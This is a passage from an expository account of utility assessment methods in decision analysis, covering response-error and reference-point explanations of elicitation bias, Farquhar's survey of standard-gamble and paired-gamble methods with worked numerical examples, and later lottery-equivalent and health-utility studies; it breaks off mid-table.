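If people use the sure sum as their reference point, their second answer is always too high. If they anchor on 0.5, it is too high when a win is unlikely and too low when a win is likely.

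Random error can produce a systematic gap, which makes it harder to rule out. Suppose a person's true certainty equivalent for [$200, 0.5, $0] is $100, but he sometimes says $80 and sometimes $120. If he says $80, the experimenter next asks what chance of winning $200 would be worth $80 to him, and his accurate answer is 0.4. If he says $120, his accurate answer is 0.6. So people who looked cautious or bold at first will look less so the second time, although their preferences haven't changed. Hershey and Schoemaker worked out the effects of error in the answers and in the utility function itself, and found that both could cause bias, but not the kind they had observed.

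Large errors should also make people's answers unstable over time. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* (1987) examined preferences among air pollution policies that differed in cost to consumers and in the resulting illness and deaths. People's direct judgments of the outcomes were quite stable over two weeks. But judging an outcome directly may be easier than matching it with a gamble, and a person who is biased the same way each time will also give stable answers.

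Hershey and Schoemaker simulated several other explanations, including anchoring, regret, a reluctance to part with what one has, strategic misstatement, and unequal attention to the probabilities and the sums. Each predicted some bias, but none alone matched the pattern in the data, whereas the shift in the reference point did.

Johnson and Schkade (1989), in *Bias in Utility Assessments*, followed up with experiments that also used both methods. They found that the size and direction of the bias depended on the probability in the gamble and on the difference between its outcomes. Giving people an explicit starting number could also change the bias's size and direction.

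These results count against the reference point as a complete explanation. In the simple version above, losses always weigh more than gains, so the probability question should make people look more cautious at every probability. A bias that changes direction fits anchoring better. But an experiment that supplies an anchor shows only that an anchor can move people's answers, not that Hershey and Schoemaker's subjects, who might have started from any number or none, were anchoring too.

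Several causes probably operate together. Distorted probabilities or a special liking for certainty can explain why standard gambles and paired gambles conflict and why utility curves shift with the probability, but neither can explain why utilities differ when an experimenter reverses a question. The reference point and anchoring are both plausible explanations for that difference, and how much each contributes probably depends on the amounts, the probabilities and how the interviewer searches for the answer.

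### Whether the theory can still guide advice

Raiffa and Savage had defended expected utility theory by arguing that people who violate it will correct themselves once they see the error. Machina cites two tests of this claim, by Kenneth MacCrimmon in 1968 and by Slovic and Tversky in 1974, and thinks they refuted it fairly convincingly. He adds that supporters then defended the theory as useful instead, comparing descriptive models to lifeboats because "you don't abandon a leaky one until something better comes along".

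An adviser can reply that none of this evidence is about what people *ought* to do. Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996), reported that most people in the field still regarded expected utility as the right standard for decisions, and that no rival theory was yet ready to use in giving advice.

One argument for that standard is that people who depart from it will choose plainly worse options, such as one with a lower chance of every good result, either directly or through a series of exchanges. Machina showed that this doesn't follow from violating independence alone. If a person's ranking is transitive and always favors better chances of better outcomes, nobody can lead him into such a choice, even if he makes both of Allais's choices. Some theories, including the 1979 version of prospect theory, do imply that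 people will sometimes choose a plainly worse option, which Machina considered a serious fault. So the case for expected utility as a standard has to rest mainly on the appeal of independence itself. Hershey and colleagues thought that expected utility theory needed changes before it could either describe or guide choices.

Even an adviser who fully accepts the standard must find the client's utilities, which Wakker and Deneffe point out is a descriptive task. For the person who feels losses twice as strongly as gains, with u($0) = 0 and u($200) = 1, the certainty equivalent implies a utility of 0.5 for $100, while the answer to the probability question implies 0.67. If he must choose between a sure $100 and the gamble [$200, 0.6, $0], an analyst using the first figure will recommend the gamble, and an analyst using the second will recommend the $100. Both analysts apply expected utility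 theory correctly, and the theory provides no reason to prefer either figure.

The analyst could show him the conflict and let him decide which answer he stands by. If he sees that he demanded a 0.67 chance only because he was already thinking of the $100 as his, he may well withdraw that answer. But Tversky's subjects mostly kept their choices, which suggests that some conflicts will be harder to resolve. Alternatively, the analyst could ask questions that are less prone to the biases, such as comparisons between two gambles, or use a theory of the biases to correct the answers.

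## Farquhar's survey, 1982 to 1984: comparing a gamble with a sure outcome

Peter Farquhar, then at the University of California, Davis, collected different ways of asking about gambles in a working paper that he revised in May 1982. In the published version, *State of the Art—Utility Assessment Methods* (Farquhar, 1984), he examined two dozen methods, half of them new.

Farquhar thought analysts relied too heavily on chaining. Chaining keeps the arithmetic simple, but behavioral research had found that it often distorts people's answers. He wanted analysts to use more than one method with each client. He expected them to need these methods mostly for decisions with several goals, such as cost and safety, because the usual models of such decisions combine a separate utility curve for each goal.

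### One missing item

Every question in the survey compares two options, [x, p, y] and [w, q, z]. The analyst fixes every item but one, and the client supplies the missing item. Farquhar names each method after the item the client supplies. If q is 1, the second option is w for sure, and the method is a standard-gamble method. In the table, a question mark stands for the client's answer.

| The client supplies | Standard-gamble methods | Paired-gamble methods |
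|---|---|---|
| A preference | Which is better, [x, p, y] or w? | Which is better, [x, p, y] or [w, q, z]? |
| A probability | [x, ?, y] matches w | [x, ?, y] matches [w, q, z] |
| A prize in a gamble (value equivalence) | [?, p, y] matches w | [?, p, y] matches [w, q, z] |
| A sure outcome (certainty equivalence) | [x, p, y] matches ? | |

Hershey and colleagues had a similar scheme in 1981 but counted value equivalence as two methods, one in which the client states the better prize and one in which she states the worse. None of the studies behind their 28 published curves had used either method.

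Farquhar divides an assessment into five steps.

1. The analyst structures the decision, chooses a scale for the outcomes and shows the client how the questions work.
2. They establish general features of her preferences, such as whether more is always better and how she feels about risk.
3. She compares gambles, and each answer restricts the values her utility function can take.
4. The analyst chooses a function that satisfies these restrictions, usually from a family of curves with the features found in step 2.
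5. He checks that her answers are consistent and that the curve reflects her preferences.

The order varies, and analysts often return to an earlier step when a client changes her mind.

Step 2 can prevent confusion later. Preference for body temperature, for example, rises to an ideal point and then falls, so a patient might find both 36°C and 38°C exactly as good as the same gamble. A question about her certainty equivalent would then have two right answers. The analyst can avoid this by splitting the range at the ideal temperature and measuring each side separately.

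### Finding the point of indifference

Every method except preference comparison needs a point of indifference, and Farquhar lists three ways to find one. One is direct estimation, in which the analyst asks what sure sum is as good as the gamble [100, 0.5, 0]. The client from Raiffa's interview, whose utility for x thousand dollars is the square root of x/100, says 25.

With convergence, the analyst offers one sure sum after another, and the subject says only whether she prefers it or the gamble. She accepts 50, refuses 10, accepts 35, refuses 20, and so on until she can't choose between the sure sum and the gamble.

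With bounding, he stops sooner. Once she has refused 20 and accepted 30, he knows that u(20) is below 0.5 and u(30) is above it. If her real decision is between a sure 30 and [100, 0.45, 0], he can already recommend the 30.

Convergence requires only simple judgments, but it takes longer and depends on every choice being right. If she carelessly accepts 20, the analyst will search below 20 and never reach 25. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) describes a model that allows for such mistakes by adding a random error to expected utility. The analyst looks for the utility function that makes the client's choices most likely, so a careless choice shifts the estimate without ruling out the right answer.

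The notation [x, p, y] leaves out the probability of y, but Farquhar advises the analyst to show the client both outcomes and both probabilities, in a table, a chart or a tree.

### Gift, purchase, sale and transfer

When a client states the sure sum she values as much as a gamble, her answer may depend on what she has at the start. Farquhar distinguishes four settings.

| Setting | The client starts with | Her answer is |
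|---|---|---|
| Gift | Neither the money nor the gamble | The sum she would be as glad to receive as the gamble |
| Purchase | The money | The most she would pay for the gamble |
| Sale | The gamble | The least she would accept for it |
| Transfer | Both | The sum she would be as willing to give up as the gamble |

In a purchase or a sale, the client can leave things as they are. If she dislikes change, she will offer too little as a buyer and ask too much as a seller. In a gift or a transfer, her position changes whichever option she picks, so a dislike of change doesn't bias her toward either one.

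However, buying and selling prices can differ even for a client who has no inertia and follows expected utility theory exactly. Lewandowski (2013), in *Risk Attitudes, Buying and Selling Price for a Lottery and Simple Strategies*, defines the two prices in terms of wealth. If a person has wealth W and the gamble's uncertain payoff is x, the selling price S and the buying price B satisfy

E[u(W + x)] = u(W + S) and E[u(W + x − B)] = u(W),

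where E stands for the expected value.

Suppose the client has 16 (again in thousands of dollars) and applies her square-root curve to her total wealth. If she owns the gamble [48, 0.5, 0], she will end up with 64 or 16. The square roots are 8 and 4, which average 6, the square root of 36. She will therefore sell for 20, which would bring her wealth to 36.

If she doesn't own the gamble and buys it for 15, she ends up with 49 or 1. The square roots are 7 and 1, and their average is 4, which is also the square root of the 16 she has now. So 15 is the most she will pay. As a buyer she could end up with only 1, where each extra dollar adds a lot of utility, but as a seller she can't end up with less than 16.

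Lewandowski proves that this holds for people whose risk aversion falls as they get richer. Whenever such a person would pay something for a gamble, she would ask more to sell it.

Wealth can't explain a large gap between the two prices when the gamble is small relative to the client's wealth. If the client had $1.6 million instead of $16,000, both prices would be about $23,910 and would differ by little more than a dollar.

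The gift setting helps to identify that cause. Suppose a client with 16 chooses between a gift of 20 and a gift of the gamble. She will have 36 if she takes the money, and 64 or 16 if she takes the gamble. A seller faces the same outcomes, so the client's answer should again be 20. An analyst who suspects that a client is attached to what she owns should therefore compare her selling price with her answer in the gift setting, not with her buying price. The Rotterdam mug experiment made this kind of comparison.

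### Three relations behind nine methods

Most of the standard-gamble methods in the survey use one of three relations between a gamble and a sure sum. Methods that use the same relation differ mainly in which item the client supplies.

| Relation | Client supplies a probability | Client supplies a prize | Client supplies a sure sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gamble is between the two ends of the range | Extreme gambles | | Fractile method |
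| The gamble is between the sums just above and just below the sure sum | Adjacent gambles | Uniform sequence, equisection | Midpoint chaining |
| The gamble is between the next sum up and the bottom of the range | Anchored gambles | Multiplication | Fractionation |

Wakker and Deneffe wrote in 1996 that the basic methods had several variations, but that nobody had proposed a new, independent method for many years. The table supports this, but the variations still matter because mistakes and biases affect them differently.

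### Asking for a probability

In the extreme gambles method, the analyst asks which probability makes [100, p, 0] as good as each sum in between. With u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, her answer is the utility of the sum:

u(x) = p.

The client gives a probability of 0.5 for 25 and 0.7 for 49. The analyst can also measure utilities beyond the range. If the client finds 100 as good as [144, p, 0], then u(144) = 1/p. She gives p as 0.83, so u(144) is about 1.2.

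No other method has simpler calculations, but every question spans the whole range, which can distort the answers if the ends are far apart. An answer may also depend on the one before it, and Farquhar suggests mixing the order of the questions to reduce this effect.

Adjacent gambles avoid the wide range. The client matches each sum xᵢ with a gamble between its neighbors, [x_(i+1), pᵢ, x_(i−1)], as in Novick and Lindley's procedure. She finds 25 as good as [49, 0.714, 0], and 49 as good as [100, 0.4, 25]. These two matches together again give u(25) = 0.5 and u(49) = 0.7.

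The analyst can choose the sums so that the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, where a little rounding does the most damage. However, he can't calculate any utility until she has answered every question, and each answer affects all the results. If she says 0.75 instead of 0.714, u(25) becomes 0.55 and u(49) becomes 0.73. With extreme gambles, a mistake about 25 would leave u(49) unchanged. (Novick and Lindley's least-squares fitting deals with such mistakes by using extra questions.)

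In the anchored gambles method, the worse prize is always the bottom of the range, so the client matches xᵢ with [x_(i+1), pᵢ, x₀]. If xₙ is the highest sum below the top of the range,

u(xᵢ) = pᵢ × p_(i+1) × … × pₙ.

She finds 49 as good as [100, 0.7, 0] and 25 as good as [49, 0.714, 0], so u(25) = 0.714 × 0.7 = 0.5. Errors multiply too, so if there are five sums between the ends and she overstates every probability by 5 percent, the utility of the lowest of the five will be 28 percent too high.

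Farquhar saw several advantages in asking for probabilities. The client's answers never become part of a later question, so the analyst can ask the questions in any order. Many people find probabilities hard to judge, but he noted that training and visual aids were available. He also thought these answers were less likely to reflect distorted attitudes to risk. That advantage looks doubtful if, as Hershey and Schoemaker later argued, a fixed sure sum becomes a reference point.

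### Asking for a prize

Most of the value equivalence methods were new to the utility literature, and Farquhar adapted several of them from psychologists' techniques for measuring sensations and attitudes. The analyst usually keeps the probability at one half.

To build a uniform sequence, the analyst picks two sums fairly close together, x₀ and x₁. He asks for the prize x₂ that makes [x₂, 0.5, x₀] as good as x₁, then for the x₃ that makes [x₃, 0.5, x₁] as good as x₂, and so on. Each sure sum is midway in utility between the two prizes, so the steps are all equal. If u(x₀) = 0 and u(x₁) = 1, then

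u(xᵢ) = i.

Starting from 0 and 4, the client answers 16, 36, 64 and 100. The square roots of the six sums are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which are evenly spaced. The analyst can also start from 100 and 64 and work down. Farquhar recommends working in one direction for quantities with a natural limit at one end, such as waiting time, and in both directions for quantities such as net assets.

The method assumes that the client gives both outcomes of an even gamble the same weight. Suppose another client has linear utility but gives the better outcome a weight of only 0.4. Starting from 0 and 4, he answers 10, 19, 32.5 and 52.75. Each step is one and a half times as wide as the last, so the analyst will draw a strongly concave curve even though his utility is linear. The analyst can detect the problem by asking which sure outcome he values as much as an even chance of 32.5 or 0. If the steps were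 equal in utility, he would say 10, but he says 13.

The method of balanced values extends a scale to the other side of a neutral point, x₀. If the analyst already knows the utility of a sum x above x₀, he asks for the sum y below it that makes [x, 0.5, y] as good as x₀. Then

u(y) = 2u(x₀) − u(x).

If the neutral point is 36, the client balances 64 with 16 and 100 with 4. No answer depends on an earlier answer from the same series, so mistakes don't build up within it.

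In practice the neutral point will often be what the client has now, and every question will then set a gain against a loss. Farquhar assumed for simplicity that all outcomes were gains and left the effect of gains and losses on these methods as an important question for research.

In the multiplication method, the worse prize is always x₀, with u(x₀) = 0, and the client states the x_(i+1) that makes [x_(i+1), p, x₀] as good as xᵢ. Each answer has 1/p times the utility of the one before:

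u(xᵢ) = (1/p)^(i−1) × u(x₁).

With p = 0.5, the utility doubles with each answer. Starting from 0 and 4, the client answers 16, 64 and 256, so her third answer is already far above 100. The method covers a wide range quickly but gives few points on the curve.

The error from a distorted probability also accumulates. If a client treats a probability of 0.5 as 0.42, each answer has about 2.38 times the utility of the one before. After five questions, the analyst assigns the last sum 32 times the utility of the first, but the correct figure is about 77.

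A uniform sequence might stop short of the largest outcome in the decision or go past it. Equisection fixes both ends, and the client divides the range between them into a given number of steps of equal utility. For three steps between 0 and 100, she has to find two sums, x₁ and x₂, such that [x₂, 0.5, 0] matches x₁ and [100, 0.5, x₁] matches x₂.

Few people could name both sums directly, so Farquhar suggests adjusting the size of the step until the sequence ends at 100. If the client tries 9 for x₁, her uniform sequence continues with 36 and 81 and falls short. If she tries 16, it continues with 64 and 144 and goes too far. It reaches 100 when x₁ is about 11.1 and x₂ about 44.4. She has to repeat the sequence several times, but she can revise an early answer that doesn't fit instead of keeping it in the scale.

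Farquhar judged the value equivalence methods less vulnerable to range effects than methods that always use the extremes. He was less sure about their chained answers, and thought only experiments could show how well the methods work.

### Asking for a sure sum

In the fractile method, the analyst chooses a set of probabilities in advance and, for each probability p, asks for the certainty equivalent of [100, p, 0]. The utility of that certainty equivalent is p. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the client answers 1, 6.25, 25, 56.25 and 81.

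The gambles are the same as in the extreme gambles method, but with a different item missing, so the two methods share many strengths and weaknesses. The calculation is immediate and a mistake affects only one point, but the range may be too wide and some of the probabilities may be too close to 0 or 1. The fractile method can't measure anything outside the range, because the certainty equivalent of a gamble always lies between its two prizes. Farquhar noted that the method was popular despite these drawbacks.

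Fractionation is multiplication in reverse. The analyst starts from a high sum x₁ and asks for the certainty equivalent of [x₁, p, 0], then uses the answer as the better prize in the next gamble. Each answer has p times the utility of the one before, so

u(xᵢ) = p^(i−1) × u(x₁).

With p = 0.5 and a start at 100, the client answers 25, 6.25 and 1.56. The analyst gets several points near the bottom of the range and none between 25 and 100. With p = 0.8 she answers 64, 41, 26.2 and 16.8, which are more evenly spread. But she needs more answers to reach the bottom of the range, and each depends on the one before. If she treats 0.8 as 0.75, the analyst will assign her fourth answer a utility of 0.41, when its true utility is 0.32.

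Chaining does have one practical advantage. Each answer in fractionation or midpoint chaining immediately adds a point to the curve, so the analyst can stop when he has enough points or when the client has to leave. With adjacent gambles, ending the interview early may leave him with no usable scale.

### How one wrong answer spreads

The fractile method with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 is used to find the same three sums as the first round of midpoint chaining, in which the client splits the range in half and then splits each half. If she answers every question correctly, the two methods give the same results. Suppose, however, that she says 30 instead of 25 for [100, 0.5, 0] but answers the others correctly.

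| Utility the analyst assigns | Fractile method: her answer | True utility | Midpoint chaining: her answer | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 0.55 | 30 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 56.25 | 0.75 | 59.9 | 0.77 |

The mistake affects one point in the fractile method, but midpoint chaining uses the 30 as a prize in the next two gambles, so every utility the analyst assigns is wrong.

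In the consistency check, she says 27.4 for the even gamble between 7.5 and 59.9, when she should repeat her earlier answer of 30. The gap of 2.6 is only about half of her mistake, so the analyst may dismiss it as imprecision. He would do better to take 27.4 as the new midpoint and repeat the questions. The next check would give 26.2, and each further round would halve the remaining error in utility.

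In a uniform sequence, a mistake has a larger effect on the sums. Suppose the client starts from 0 and 4, says 20 instead of 16, and then answers correctly.

| Utility the analyst assigns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sequence | 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Sequence after the mistake | 0 | 4 | 20 | 48 | 89 | 141 |

An error of 4 has grown to 41 by the last answer. *Lottery Equivalents* warned that chaining could magnify a bias. Whether it also magnifies a single mistake depends on where the later questions lie. In midpoint chaining, each new answer falls between two sums the analyst already has, so an early error, measured in utility, shrinks as the chain continues. In a uniform sequence, each new answer lies beyond the earlier ones, so the error grows.

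The curve is less distorted than one would expect from the sums. Every step after the first is too large by the same amount of utility, so these steps are still equal to one another, and only the step from 0 to 4 is out of proportion. If the analyst rescales the curve so that u(100) = 1, he gets about 0.52 for u(25) instead of 0.5.

A mistake in the first answer does the most harm in either method, because all the later questions depend on it. In midpoint chaining, the first question also has the widest range, and the client answers it when she has had the least practice.

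## Farquhar's survey: comparing two gambles, and choosing a method

Every standard-gamble method compares a gamble with a sure outcome, which Farquhar called a fundamental asymmetry. If people give sure outcomes too much weight, as Tversky's experiment with the sure $45 suggested, the form of the question biases their answers, and changing the sums or probabilities will not remove the bias. The obvious remedy is to have the client compare two gambles instead. Farquhar found little research on such comparisons, and many of the paired-gamble methods in his survey were new.

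### What removing the sure outcome achieves

Suppose an analyst wants to know the utility of 49 (in thousands of dollars) on a scale where u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. With a standard gamble, he asks which probability p makes [100, p, 0] as good as a sure 49, and that p is u(49). With paired gambles, he asks which p makes [100, p, 0] as good as [49, 0.5, 0]. The theory implies p = 0.5 × u(49), so he doubles p to get the utility.

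The table shows the results for three clients with the square-root curve used earlier, for which u(49) = 0.7. One follows the theory. Another gives any sure outcome 10 percent more weight than the theory does. The last treats every probability between 0 and 1 as if it were a quarter closer to 0.5.

| Client | Answer with the sure 49 | Utility recorded | Answer with [49, 0.5, 0] | Utility recorded |
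|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the theory | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Overweights sure outcomes | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Distorts probabilities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The paired question eliminates the error for the client who overweights sure outcomes, but for the client who distorts probabilities, it makes the error larger and reverses its direction. The standard question alone doesn't distinguish these two clients, and the paired question alone doesn't distinguish the first two, so an analyst has to ask both to tell all three apart.

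The paired question also magnifies ordinary imprecision, because the analyst doubles the client's answer. If the answer is off by 0.05, the recorded utility is off by 0.1.

### Preferences, probabilities and prizes

With two gambles, the client can supply a preference, a probability or a prize, but not a certainty equivalent.

In a preference comparison, the analyst might ask whether she prefers [100, 0.5, 0] or [49, 0.5, 16]. She prefers the second gamble, which implies u(49) + u(16) > u(100) + u(0), or

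u(16) − u(0) > u(100) − u(49).

So the step from 0 to 16 is worth more to her than the step from 49 to 100. Enough such answers produce what Farquhar calls an ordered metric scale, which ranks differences in utility as well as the utilities themselves. The questions are easy, but each answer gives only an inequality, so the analyst needs many of them. Suppes and Walsh measured sailors' utilities from such choices in 1959. But the only practical applications Farquhar could report were consistency checks and tests of whether a client's preferences about one goal, such as cost, depend on how well she does on another, such as safety.

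If the client supplies a probability, both prizes of the fixed gamble must lie within the range of the other one. In the paired version of extreme gambles, she compares [100, p, 0] with an even chance of the sums just above and just below the one that interests the analyst. For the sums 25 and 49, the analyst asks two questions:

- Which p makes [100, p, 0] as good as [49, 0.5, 0]? She says 0.35, so u(49) = 0.7.
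- Which p makes [100, p, 0] as good as [100, 0.5, 25]? She says 0.75, so u(25) = 0.5.

Farquhar intended his restrictions on the gambles to guarantee a definite answer, but this version fails whenever the number of sums between the lowest and the highest is odd. Suppose those sums are 9, 25 and 49. The fixed gambles are then [25, 0.5, 0], [49, 0.5, 9] and [100, 0.5, 25]. The client's answers to the first and last both give u(25) = 0.5, and her answer to the middle one shows only that u(9) and u(49) add up to 1. They could be 0.3 and 0.7, or 0.2 and 0.8. One more question about either sum would determine both utilities, but the analyst has to notice that he needs to ask it.

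The anchored version avoids this problem. The client compares [x_(i+1), p, 0] with [xᵢ, 0.5, 0], so each answer gives the ratio of the utilities of two neighboring sums.

When the client supplies a prize, the analyst can use the equal-difference question from the Stanford experiments. For example, he asks which prize makes [?, 0.5, 4] as good as [36, 0.5, 16]. She says 64, so the step from 36 to 64 equals the step from 4 to 16 in utility. One such answer relates four utilities, so he usually needs further comparisons to find them all. Using [36, 0.5, 16] in every question simplifies the task. She then pairs 81 with 1 and 100 with 0. Once he knows the utilities of the larger sums, he can calculate those of the smaller ones.

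Farquhar also adapted the multiplication method. The client states the x_(i+1) that makes [x_(i+1), α, 0] as good as [xᵢ, β, 0], where β is larger than α. Each answer then has β/α times the utility of the one before. With α = 0.4, β = 0.5 and a starting value of 16, she answers 25, 39, 61 and 95, each with a utility a quarter higher than the last. The standard-gamble method is the special case where β is 1.

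The paired version has an advantage because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. A client who shrinks both by the same proportion will give correct answers. The client who treats probabilities as closer to 0.5 than they are will still give wrong answers, but the error is smaller with paired gambles. After four answers, the analyst believes utility has grown to 2.4 times its starting value, while the true figure is 1.9 with these paired gambles and 3.6 with standard gambles that use a probability of 0.8.

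### Difficult even for experienced subjects

Novick and colleagues had tried paired gambles at Iowa. One of their questions asked for the probability p that makes two gambles on a student's grade average equally good, [3.0, p, 1.5] and [2.5, p, 2.0]. The same p appears in both, an arrangement that Farquhar calls interlocking. At the point of indifference,

p/(1 − p) = [u(2.0) − u(1.5)] / [u(3.0) − u(2.5)].

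If the step from 1.5 to 2.0 is worth one and a half times as much as the step from 2.5 to 3.0, the answer is 0.6.

Novick and colleagues used the procedure in some informal assessments and were not convinced that it was useful. Even experienced subjects found it difficult, and fatigue and boredom were "definite problems". People tended not to consider their answers carefully. Novick and colleagues also suspected a new bias, because the prizes in one gamble of each pair were always closer together than the prizes in the other. They gave a probability of 0.9 that the procedure would be unpopular and ineffective unless they could simplify it, but they did not abandon it.

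Part of the difficulty may come from the interlocking. In an ordinary probability question, raising p improves only one option, so the client can adjust p until the two match. In the Iowa question, raising p improves both gambles, and she has to judge which improves more. The anchored version and the equal-difference question don't have this complication and may be easier. The Iowa experience is a warning about one demanding form of paired gamble, and it is based on informal trials.

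The interlocked questions may also leave gaps in the scale. The example compares the step from 1.5 to 2.0 with the step from 2.5 to 3.0, but leaves out the step from 2.0 to 2.5. If every question uses four neighboring grades this way, the analyst never learns how any step compares with the next one, and needs another kind of question to find out.

### Splitting a range in two

An analyst may also combine different kinds of question in one interview, which Farquhar calls a hybrid method. Methods that need a whole block of answers, such as adjacent gambles and equisection, seemed less prone to some biases than methods with simpler arithmetic. By 1982, interactive computer programs could solve the equations, so Farquhar thought analysts no longer needed to prioritize simple arithmetic. He was developing a way to examine the equations that a set of questions would produce, partly to check in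 advance whether those equations would determine every utility.

Farquhar used the variable range method, which Krzysztofowicz and Duckstein proposed in 1980, to illustrate the problem. To avoid the extreme first question in midpoint chaining, they divided the range at a point m, applied the method to each part separately, and then asked a question that was supposed to link them.

Suppose the analyst divides the range from 0 to 100 at 36. The client finds 9 as good as [36, 0.5, 0], and 64 as good as [100, 0.5, 36]. So 9 is halfway up the lower part in utility and 64 is halfway up the upper part. If k stands for u(36), then

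u(9) = k/2 and u(64) = (1 + k)/2.

The analyst still has to find k, which determines how much of the total utility belongs to each part. Krzysztofowicz and Duckstein's linking question asks for the certainty equivalent of a gamble with one prize from each part, such as [64, 0.5, 9]. The client says 30.25, which gives

u(30.25) = 0.5 × u(64) + 0.5 × u(9) = (1 + 2k)/4.

But the analyst doesn't know u(30.25) either. Her answer gives him one new equation and one new unknown, so he still can't determine k. If k is 0.6, then u(30.25) is 0.55, and if k is 0.8, then u(30.25) is 0.65. Both pairs of values fit everything she has said. Her answer shows only that k is more than 0.5, because 30.25 must have a lower utility than 36.

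Farquhar repaired the method by fixing the sure outcome at the dividing point and asking for a probability. In the example, the client states the p that makes [64, p, 9] as good as 36, and no new sum enters the calculation. More generally, let L be a sum in the lower part, a fraction l of the way from the bottom to m in utility, and let U be a sum in the upper part, a fraction h of the way from m to the top. Compared with m for sure, the gamble [U, p, L] offers a gain of h × (1 − u(m)) with probability p and a loss of (1 − l) × u(m) with probability 1 − p. At indifference these balance:

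p × h × (1 − u(m)) = (1 − p) × (1 − l) × u(m).

Rearranging gives

u(m)/(1 − u(m)) = ph / [(1 − p)(1 − l)].

The client says 0.6. Because h and l are both one half, the right-hand side is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so u(36) = 0.6. The analyst can now calculate u(9) = 0.3 and u(64) = 0.8, which are both correct, without having offered a gamble between 0 and 100.

However, the whole curve now depends heavily on one probability, and the question still includes a sure outcome. If the client thinks of the 36 as already hers and feels losses twice as strongly as gains, she will say 0.75 instead of 0.6. The analyst will then set u(36) at 0.75 and draw a curve with a sharp bend at 36, although that point is special only because he chose to divide the range there.

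Splitting the range also can't help when the worst outcome is what makes a gamble hard to consider. *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* gives the example of a patient whose rule against suicide makes it hard to consider a gamble with a 50 percent chance of immediate death. The patient will look more averse to risk than another method might suggest. After the split, death is still the worst outcome in the lower part.

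Farquhar thought combining midpoint chaining with equisection or adjacent gambles was promising because the result might withstand several kinds of bias. But he acknowledged that nobody had a way to identify and measure the biases of the separate methods. Without one, an analyst can't predict whether the biases of two combined methods will cancel or add up.

### Which method to choose

The table compares the main methods. In the last column, "optional" means that the method has a well-known extra question for checking consistency.

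| Method | The client supplies | Sure outcome? | Answers chained? | Extreme range? | Check built in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme gambles | Probability | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Adjacent gambles | Probability | Yes | No | No | Optional |
| Anchored gambles | Probability | Yes | No | One question | No |
| Uniform sequence | Prize | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Multiplication | Prize | Yes | Yes | Later questions | No |
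| Equisection | Several prizes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fractile method | Sure sum | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fractionation | Sure sum | Yes | Yes | First question | No |
| Midpoint chaining | Sure sum | Yes | Yes | First question | Optional |
| Repaired variable range | Sure sums and a probability | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Paired preferences | Preference | No | No | Analyst's choice | With enough questions |
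| Interlocking neighbors | Probability | No | No | No | No |
| Equal differences | Prize | No | Usually | Analyst's choice | Optional |
| Paired multiplication | Prize | No | Yes | Later questions | No |
| Local coherence | Probability | In one of two comparisons | No | Analyst's choice | Yes |

No method avoids every problem. Interlocking neighbors comes closest in theory, but people at Iowa found it tiring. Local coherence, one of the Iowa computer programs, is the only method in the table that checks every answer.

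Farquhar did not name a best method, but he advised analysts to use more than one and to rely less on chaining. The table can help them choose methods with different weaknesses, because two methods that share a weakness can agree and both be wrong. For example, the client who gives sure outcomes 10 percent too much weight will produce the same curve with extreme gambles as with the fractile method, and that curve will be too high throughout. An analyst who wants to check a curve from either method should add some paired gambles.

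An analyst who uses several methods also has to decide what to do when they disagree. The options Farquhar lists include keeping the largest set of mutually consistent answers and trying to reconcile the rest, fitting an approximate curve to all the answers, and using a model in which people make random errors. None of these is satisfactory if the methods have different systematic biases. For example, the largest consistent set may just be the answers from whichever method used the most questions.

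Farquhar bases his judgments about the methods mostly on arguments about which biases each is likely to suffer. Experiments gave these arguments some support by showing that sure outcomes, wide ranges and the form of the answer can all affect people's choices. But researchers had tested few of the methods side by side on the same people. Novick and colleagues were preparing such an experiment in 1979, with two ways of answering and four kinds of comparison, each with or without a final least-squares fit. In 1982 Farquhar still quoted only their informal impressions of paired gambles. *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, which reported experiments comparing the two most frequently used methods, appeared a year after the published survey.

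Farquhar left many topics for later research, including gambles with three or more outcomes, ways of displaying gambles, and how alternatives to expected utility theory might affect measurement. For paired gambles, he thought the key question was whether they would reduce bias enough to justify the extra effort. That depends on the client as well as the method. Paired gambles help a great deal with a client who strongly favors certainty, but may not help with one who mainly distorts probabilities. A tired client may also answer so carelessly that the random errors outweigh any bias the method removes.

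## Methods since the survey, 1986 to 2026

Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville gave an early answer to Farquhar's question about paired gambles in *Lottery Equivalents*, published two years after his survey.

### Lottery equivalents

McCord and de Neufville's questions have the same form as the paired question about 49 in the previous section. The analyst fixes a gamble [x, p, 0], with sums in thousands of dollars, and asks which probability q makes [100, q, 0] equally good. With u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1,

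u(x) = q/p.

Every gamble pays either a single prize or the worst outcome, and no answer is used in a later question. The analyst therefore avoids sure outcomes, chaining, and constantly shifting ranges. McCord and de Neufville reported that their experiments supported the procedure.

Medical researchers also tried "risk-risk" questions, in which both options are risky. In their usual standard gamble, a person compares living in some state of ill health for certain with a gamble between full health and death. Dolan, Jones-Lee and Loomes compared the two methods in *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities* (1995) and found that the standard gamble gave substantially higher utilities. The certainty effect would produce this result, but they also considered two other explanations, a bias toward the status quo and the greater difficulty of the risk-risk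 questions.

Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, measured the gap by asking 65 economics students at the University of Murcia five kinds of question, in sessions at least a week apart. One set of questions concerned health state A, which involved moderate pain, some anxiety, and some trouble walking and washing. The table shows the median answers for a duration of 24 years. In the second and third rows, p is the student's own answer to the first question. The last column is calculated from the medians, with death at 0, full health at 1, and every year of life counting equally.

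| Question | Median answer | Utility of state A |
|---|---|---|
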